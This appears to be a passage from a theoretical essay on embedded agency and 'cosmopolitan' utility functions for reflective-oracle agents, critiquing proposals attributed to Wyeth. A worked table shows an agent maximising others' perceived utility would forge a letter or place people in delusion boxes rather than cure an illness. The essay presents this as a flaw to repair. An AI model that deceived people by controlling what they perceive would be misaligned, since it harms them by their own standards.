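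In a world run by a machine with a reflective oracle, it is difficult to identify agents by their calls to the oracle. Wyeth notes that the machine can call the oracle for many purposes, and it may not make sense to assign each call to a hypothetical agent. For example, a weather forecast that needs a probability to ten binary places takes ten calls, while an agent choosing among five actions takes four and a computable person takes none.

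It might seem better to count only calls that compare the values of two actions. But every call with p = 1/2 has this form. Suppose the call is about a machine M that always halts and outputs 1 with probability m. Imagine an agent that wants to guess M's output, with utility 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one. Guessing 1 is worth m and guessing 0 is worth 1 − m, so the agent would ask about a machine that outputs 1 with probability

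[m − (1 − m) + 1]/2 = m

This question is the same as the original, so the oracle's answer is the best action of an imaginary guesser, even if the program calling the oracle only forecasts rain.

Even after finding an agent, one has to decide where its history begins. *Embedded Agency* observes that an environment much larger than the agent may contain copies of it, in which case the agent has no well-defined input and output channels. A robot's percepts could be the light on its camera, the stored image, or a summary that one part of its program passes to another. Each choice gives a different history, and a utility function may rate these histories differently.

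### Beings that are not powerful reasoners

Wyeth suggests counting only agents as powerful as the agent itself. If the standard is unlimited computing power, this would exclude every human and animal, even those that are suffering, but fully count a perfect reasoner that feels nothing.

The formalism does not require this restriction. The reflective class contains all computable policies, so agent 2 could be a person, a mouse, or a thermostat with temperature readings as percepts and "on" and "off" as actions. To exclude the thermostat and keep the mouse, designers need a criterion of consciousness, which the cosmopolitan utility was supposed to make unnecessary. Histories are a poor basis for such a criterion, because two beings with the same inputs and outputs have the same history even if only one of them feels anything.

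Someone also has to specify u₂. In the formal model, each percept contains a numerical reward, so u₂ can be the sum of the rewards. A mouse's nerves carry no such number, and we can infer its utility from its behaviour only if we also know what it believes. A patient who is in pain but cannot move can be modelled as an agent with only one available action, but there is no behaviour from which to infer the patient's utility.

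### Delusion boxes for everyone else

A more basic fault is that the sum depends on what the other agents perceive, so it can favour deceiving them even when the list of agents and their utilities is complete.

Suppose the friend's utility is 1 if a letter reports that their daughter is well, and 0 otherwise. Agent 1 can pay for a treatment that cures the daughter with probability 0.7, or forge a letter that the friend will certainly believe. If the friend is the only other agent on the list, forging has an expected utility of 1 and the treatment has 0.7.

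Adding the daughter to the list, with a utility of 1 if she feels well and 0 if she does not, may not solve this. Agent 1 could put both of them in delusion boxes, which replace their percepts with better ones.

| Action | Friend | Daughter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for the treatment | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| Forge the letter | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Put both in delusion boxes | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The treatment now has higher utility than the forged letter, but the boxes have higher utility than either. Adding people to the list does not change this, because agent 1 can give each of them a box. Agent 1 has no motive to deceive itself about these people, and may know exactly how ill the daughter is.

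The sum is non-solipsistic in Wyeth's sense, but it gives the same value to any two worlds in which everyone's histories are the same, however much the worlds otherwise differ. It is therefore still solipsistic for the group as a whole. Subtracting utility for installing boxes helps only if the function can identify a box in every world. Penalising an agent for tampering with its own percepts had the same problem.

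A hedonist could accept the result, at least if the boxes do make people feel better. But if most people also value other things, as the experience machine surveys suggest, an agent that puts them in boxes fails them by their own standards, even if they never find out.

### Agents that care about one another

The natural fix is to let each agent's utility depend on the world. Let x be everything that happens in the world, whether or not anyone perceives it, and let v₂(x) be the friend's utility. If the friend wants the daughter to be well, v₂(x) is 0 when she is ill, even if the letters say she is well. A cosmopolitan agent that maximises v₁(x) + v₂(x) then has no reason to forge the letters.

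The repair brings back the search through the program, because v₂ has to find the daughter in x. It also creates a circle if agents care about each other's utility. Let b₁(x) and b₂(x) measure how well things go for each agent apart from this concern, and let c be the weight each gives to the other's utility:

v₁ = b₁ + c × v₂ and v₂ = b₂ + c × v₁

Substituting the second equation into the first gives

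v₁ = (b₁ + c × b₂)/(1 − c²)

If b₁ and b₂ are both 1 and c is 1/2, each agent's utility is 2. If c is 1, so that each agent gives the other's utility as much weight as its own interests, adding the equations gives b₁ + b₂ = 0, so there is no solution unless the two agents' interests cancel out. If c is 2 and b₁ and b₂ are again both 1, the formula gives each agent a utility of −1, although things are going well for both.

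If n agents all give each other the same positive weight c, their utilities behave sensibly only if c is below 1/(n − 1), which is 1/9 for ten agents. Agents can still care a great deal about each other within this limit, because each also cares about the others' concern for everyone else. With ten agents and c = 0.1, each agent gives any other agent's interests half as much weight as its own.

Designers could avoid the circle by adding up only the interests b₁, b₂ and so on. A daughter on the list would then count once, through her own interests, and her parent's concern for her would add nothing. One advantage is that a child with five devoted relatives would not count for more than an orphan. But designers would have to separate people's own interests from their concern for others, and a parent may regard their daughter's health as part of how well their own life is going.

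Reflective oracles may offer another way to handle this circularity, since they already make circular definitions of best policies consistent. If utilities lie between 0 and 1, one can represent each agent's utility in a given world as the probability that some machine outputs 1, and let the machines query the oracle about each other. Suppose each agent's utility vᵢ is the average of its own interests bᵢ and the other agent's utility. If b₁ = 1 and b₂ = 0, the only consistent utilities are v₁ = 2/3 and v₂ = 1/3.

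But a consistent answer may be arbitrary. If two perfect altruists each care only about the other's utility, the only constraint is v₁ = v₂. Any shared value from 0 to 1 is then consistent, and a reflective oracle may assign a different one to each world. It could give both agents 0.9 in a world with a famine and 0.2 in a world with a good harvest. Both would then prefer the famine, although neither cares about the famine itself.
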